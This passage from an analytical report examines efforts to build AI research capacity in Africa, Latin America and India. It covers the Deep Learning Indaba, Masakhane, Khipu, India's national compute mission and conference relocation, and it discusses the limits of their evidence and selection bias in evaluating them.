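The group with both compute and an engineer matters most for policy. If it did much better than the other three, buying chips alone would most benefit the institutions that already had the most capacity, as free journals did.

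## Case reports on building research capacity

Without such trials, most evidence on how to build research capacity comes from people who have tried it and written up the results. Volunteers in Africa and Latin America have set up training meetings and research networks on small budgets, India's government has spent heavily on computing power, and the leading conferences have experimented with where they meet. The organisers usually document well what they did and who came, but they have much less evidence on whether their efforts changed who publishes.

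### Deep Learning Indaba

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual week of machine learning classes and research talks for Africans, run by volunteers. The first, in Johannesburg in 2017, drew 330 delegates and had 22 African countries represented, according to the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*. The meeting has since travelled around the continent, most recently to Lagos in 2026. Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures for the two previous years:

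| | Senegal, 2024 | Rwanda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People attending in person | over 600 | 988 |
| Travel grants | 200 | 390 |
| Research posters | 150 | 277 |
| Papers submitted | 62 | about 95 |

Participants take coding tutorials, present posters and meet senior researchers who act as mentors. The organisation also supports local versions, called IndabaX, with grants that average $2,000. In 2025, 44 of these events reached about 6,000 people, with grants totalling roughly $88,000.

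In 2025, the Indaba published its first full proceedings, with 19 peer-reviewed papers. Sub-Saharan Africa alone was credited with at least 2,000 AI papers in 2024, so the proceedings add little to the continent's total. Any large effect the Indaba has on research must come through what participants do afterwards. Survey respondents gave it 4.5 out of 5 for shaping their ideas about future study or careers, and some reported finding thesis supervisors or collaborators there. The organisers acknowledge that they have not systematically documented longer-term effects. They plan to survey participants again after six and twelve months, but that is too soon to see how most doctoral students' careers turn out.

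Most of the best-known donors are foreign, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the British government. However, the largest donor supplies less than 15 per cent of the budget, so the Indaba could probably survive the loss of any one donor. It would be in more danger if technology companies all cut their spending in the same year.

### Masakhane

Several research communities grew out of the Indaba. The best documented is Masakhane, a network for research on African languages that began at the 2019 meeting. Shortly before that meeting, only 5 of 2,695 author affiliations at the main language technology conferences were African.

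*Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer et al., 2020) explains how a newcomer could take part without a degree or a computer with a GPU. The newcomer opened a ready-made program, chose an African language, and loaded texts in both that language and English. The program then trained a translation model on a Google chip that was free to use, and the newcomer published the code and results for others to check. Members helped each other online and in weekly video meetings.

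By February 2020, the network had 144 participants in 17 African countries and two countries elsewhere. Twenty-five of them had published a total of 30 results, covering 28 languages. About one participant in six had produced a result within the first few months, which is a respectable rate for unpaid beginners.

Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) reported in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that the network had more than 400 participants and benchmarks for over 30 languages. Speakers had judged the translations for about a third of those languages. Participants could move between roles, so someone who joined to translate school materials might learn to train models. In ordinary data labelling, by contrast, speakers supply the data and others do the research.

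Free tools also had limits. Much of the text came from a collection written for missionary purposes, and a model trained on religious texts may translate a medical leaflet badly. The free chips were adequate for small translation models in 2020 but would not be enough to train a large modern one.

Nekoto and colleagues also report that 86.5 per cent of survey respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. This seems to mean 32 of 37 people, since Orife and colleagues report 37 respondents. About three-quarters of the members at the time did not respond, and satisfied members were probably more likely to do so.

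### How Masakhane credits contributors

Both papers list ∀, the logic symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community. Orife and colleagues also put the 25 named authors in random order, "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". A translator with no scientific training can therefore appear in the same list as a professor, with no sign of who ranks higher.

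The usual measures of research leadership do not work with this authorship system. The affiliation given for ∀ is "Masakhane, Africa", which is not a country, so a database that records the first author's country will have none to record. If it instead uses the first named author on the paper with randomised author order, each of the 25 had a 4 per cent chance of being listed first, however much work they did. Ezugwu and colleagues' method of counting African first authors would therefore not work on such a paper, even though Africans founded and led the project.

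Equal credit may also disadvantage the people who did most of the work. A student who needs a first-authored paper for a job application gains less from one with shared credit, and an employer cannot tell from a randomly ordered author list who organised the project and who trained a single model.

### Foreign money and local choices

Masakhane began with volunteers and free computing, but it now depends heavily on foreign grants. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the network, lists the Lacuna Fund and Germany's development agency among the funders of earlier projects. ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa’s digital language gap* names Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian government aid bodies as supporters of a later project.

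The Hub's largest recent programme, LINGUA Africa, offers grants of up to $250,000 for work on African languages. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), it attracted more than 800 applications, 85 per cent of them from Africa, and made 26 awards. The awards therefore total at most $6.5 million, and about 97 per cent of applications were unsuccessful. Demand evidently far exceeded the funding, though the number of applications does not show how many were good.

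The list of winners in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* has 26 lead organisations, of which 21 are in Africa, three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates. African applicants thus did about as well as others. Not every lead organisation based in Africa is a local one, since one of the Kenyan awards went to the World Health Organization. Microsoft thanks the Gates Foundation and Google.org for helping to evaluate and select projects, so the donors had some say in who won.

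Most of the projects will produce speech recordings, datasets or tools for clinics, farms and schools. They could be very useful without adding much to the number of papers from Africa.

### Two decades of research on African languages

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of growth around Masakhane. The team searched titles and abstracts for the names of 54 African countries, 517 languages and several research communities, and found 36,494 papers. Two AI models screened the papers, then people checked those likely to be relevant and kept 1,902.

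| | 2006 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 21 | 287 |
| Authors | 78 | 1,103 |

Both numbers grew about fourteenfold, and growth sped up sharply after 2019. Belay and colleagues credit both new grassroots communities and new models that could learn many languages at once and needed less data for each. Because the two arrived together, the trend cannot show how much each contributed. A fairer test would compare African languages with similarly neglected languages elsewhere that had the same models but no network like Masakhane. The team also has a stake in the answer, because it includes Masakhane members and a co-founder of the Indaba.

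The survey selects papers by subject, regardless of where their authors work, but its list of institutions gives a rough idea of where the research is done. The University of Pretoria comes first with 53 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. African institutions make up about a third of those listed with at least six papers. Africans abroad wrote some of the papers from institutions elsewhere. Belay and colleagues do not break affiliations down by year, so the survey cannot show whether the African share is rising.

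Funding also comes mainly from outside Africa. Of the 412 papers with identifiable support, 52 acknowledged the US National Science Foundation, 47 Google and 42 South Africa's National Research Foundation. South Africa is the only African country whose government is among the leading funders.

Local universities may influence which languages get attention. Amharic, Ethiopia's main working language, has 57 million speakers and 204 papers, while Nigerian Pidgin has 121 million speakers and only 25 papers. Three Ethiopian universities (Addis Ababa, Bahir Dar and Wollo) are among the institutions with more than ten papers. Belay and colleagues likewise think institutional support matters more than the number of speakers.

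The case reports also describe an obstacle that grants alone would not remove. Many African universities promote staff for journal articles and give little credit for conference papers. Researchers there may therefore have good reason not to submit even strong work to leading conferences, which would reduce Africa's presence at them even if reviewers rejected no papers.

### Khipu

Researchers followed the Indaba's example and started Khipu, a similar meeting for Latin America, in Montevideo in 2019. Distance is a particular problem in the region. KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2021) notes that a typical flight from Mexico City to Buenos Aires cost about $850, compared with $450 from Cairo to Johannesburg.

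The first meeting received 1,030 applications and accepted 203, after at least two reviewers had judged each one anonymously. With speakers, organisers and sponsors' staff, 332 people attended. The meeting cost $238,861, or about $720 per person, all paid by sponsors. The total would have covered about 100 of the student's training runs at the price given earlier. Every student and academic based in Latin America who asked for a travel or accommodation grant received one.

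The second meeting, in 2023, cost $266,835, which sponsors again covered in full, according to KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025). The third drew more than 800 people to Santiago in 2025, according to Inria Chile's *El rol de Inria y la colaboración academia-industria en inteligencia artificial*. The next meeting is due in São Paulo in April 2027.

Khipu's clearest research result came from free computing power. In 2019, Google offered each participant free use of up to 25 of its specialised AI chips for several months. Some participants used them to train BETO, a language model built only on Spanish text, and released it for anyone to download. They evidently had the skills and data already but lacked the computing power. One success does not show how many other participants could have made use of the chips, but it is a good argument for combining training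 with computing power.

An effect on the region's output is much harder to find. The 2019 organisers put Latin America's share of peer-reviewed AI publications at roughly 3 per cent. Stanford HAI put it at 1.9 per cent for 2024, excluding papers of unknown origin. The databases differ, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign in these figures that the region is catching up. It would be unreasonable to expect a meeting of a few hundred people every two or more years to change that.

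Khipu has also supported local events since 2024, with grants of up to $5,000. It reports more than 30 events in ten countries, with over 4,700 participants in total. About half of the first year's participants attended a single event in Argentina that shared its venue with two established computing conferences, so some of them would probably have been there anyway.

### India's public compute

In March 2024, India's government approved a five-year national AI mission with a budget of about $1.25 billion, nearly 4,700 times the cost of Khipu's 2023 meeting. The mission gives Indian companies, universities and public bodies subsidised access to about 38,000 GPUs. Running continuously, they could complete nearly 580,000 of the student's 72-hour runs in a year, though companies building large models will use many of the GPUs.

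In Hung's count, more than four-fifths of the rise in India's share of the world's AI papers since 2000 came by 2015, long before the mission began. The mission therefore cannot explain why India publishes so many papers. India built its output with universities, students and cheaper research, without a national stock of AI chips.

India's weakness is in the most prominent work, where compute might help more. It had only four credits among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, and at most about 1 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2025.

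It is too early to judge the mission by either measure. Work on most of the top-cited papers of 2024 began before researchers could use the mission's chips, and few of the experiments it has supported could have reached a conference by 2025. If a shortage of compute was the main obstacle, India's share at NeurIPS should rise noticeably over the next two or three years. If it does not, the more likely obstacles are a lack of experienced supervisors, the loss of top graduates to other countries, or a preference for applied work that these conferences seldom accept.

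Indian taxpayers fund India's mission, so it depends less on foreign donors than the Indaba or Khipu do, but it still needs chips that American companies design. China's rise, the best-known case of state support, also required far more than compute.

### Where conferences meet

Moving a conference is a cheaper way to include researchers who struggle to get visas or pay for long flights. After Canada refused visas to African researchers travelling to NeurIPS, ICLR planned to hold its 2020 meeting in Addis Ababa. The pandemic forced the organisers to move it online, and ICLR first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali. Rwanda issues visas on arrival, which removed one of the main barriers for African participants.

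Three years after ICLR was held in Kigali, low-income countries, including Rwanda, Uganda and Ethiopia, still had almost no papers at the conference, so any increase since then must have been extremely small.

This does not mean the meeting failed. Holding a conference in Kigali makes it easier to attend, but it doesn't give anyone in Kigali more time, chips or experienced colleagues to write papers with. Someone who found a doctoral supervisor there in 2023 might not publish at ICLR until 2027 or later, and might be working in another country by then. A better early measure would be how many African participants found new co-authors, since meeting in person seems to encourage joint work.

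Attendance figures are a poor guide to how much a conference builds research capacity. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) warns that the usual totals combine in-person and online attendance. Virtual meetings often draw larger and more international audiences, so ICLR's move online in 2020 may have let more Africans follow the conference but deprived them of the chance to meet anyone in person.

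Recent conferences have been held in more locations, though seldom in poor countries. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, and ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro in 2026, both in upper-middle-income countries. NeurIPS (2026) announced a main meeting in Sydney from 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Of its 102 workshops, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta.

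The organisers say they want to provide fair access to participants worldwide. With three sites, a researcher in Accra can apply for a visa to any of three countries, but all three are high-income countries where hotels and meals are expensive. At best, most African researchers will have a shorter flight because they can go to Paris.

### Papers, leadership and people who stay

The cases can be compared on whether a country publishes more, whether its own researchers lead more of the work, and whether those researchers stay in the country.

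| | More papers | More locally led papers | Researchers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Indaba | 19 in its 2025 proceedings | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
| Masakhane | Strong growth in its subject since 2019, partly for other reasons | Led from Africa, but author order cannot show it | Not yet measured |
| Khipu | One notable model, no count of papers | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |
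| India's AI mission | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| ICLR in Kigali | No visible change at ICLR by 2026 | No visible change at ICLR by 2026 | Not yet measured |

A country's long-term research capacity depends most on whether its researchers stay, and the programmes could make them more or less likely to do so. A student who meets collaborators close to home has more reason to stay. But sponsors also come to recruit. At Khipu in 2019, 75 of the 332 participants came through sponsors and partners, and the organisers presented the companies' stands as a route to jobs. When a participant moves from Kampala to a laboratory in London, Uganda loses a researcher, even if the move is a success for the programme.

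Author lists would make this fairly easy to track. Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder of the Indaba, and Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad both co-wrote Nekoto et al. (2020) and Belay et al. (2025). Marivate was at the University of Pretoria at the time of both papers. Muhammad listed Bayero University in Kano and the University of Porto in 2020, and Imperial College London in 2025. Two careers are too few to generalize from, but a researcher could follow several hundred participants in the same way.

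### The applicants who were turned away

Organisers choose promising people, so even a good record of participants' careers would not show what a programme achieved. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places. Of the applicants, 200 are strong and have a 50 per cent chance of publishing within five years, and the other 800 have a 10 per cent chance. If the organisers admit 120 strong applicants and 80 others, 34 per cent of those admitted will publish, compared with 14 per cent of those rejected. Even if the programme had no effect, it would seem to have more than doubled participants' chances of publishing.

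The choice of cases adds a similar bias. The Indaba, Masakhane and Khipu are well documented because they survived and found money for staff, websites and reports. If a reading group in Niamey broke up after its founder emigrated, it would leave no report, although a funder might learn more from it. The Indaba does disclose that 3 of the 47 local events it selected in 2025 never took place, because of organisational or funding problems.

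Nobody outside the organisations seems to check most of their figures. The Indaba's 2025 report gives the number of African countries represented as both 43 and 47. KHIPU says it has trained more than 1,200 people "across four flagship editions since 2019", but the fourth does not take place until 2027. These small slips do not suggest dishonesty, but they show why funders should not rely on such totals alone when deciding what works.

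The organisers already have the data for a much better study, which would compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as suggested earlier for grants. Khipu turned down 827 applicants in 2019, and the Indaba had about three times as many applicants as attendees in 2025. The comparison would have to allow for the organisers' efforts to balance gender, country and field, which also affected who got in. Seven years have passed since the 2019 applications, long enough to look up what each group has published, how often they were first authors and where they work now.
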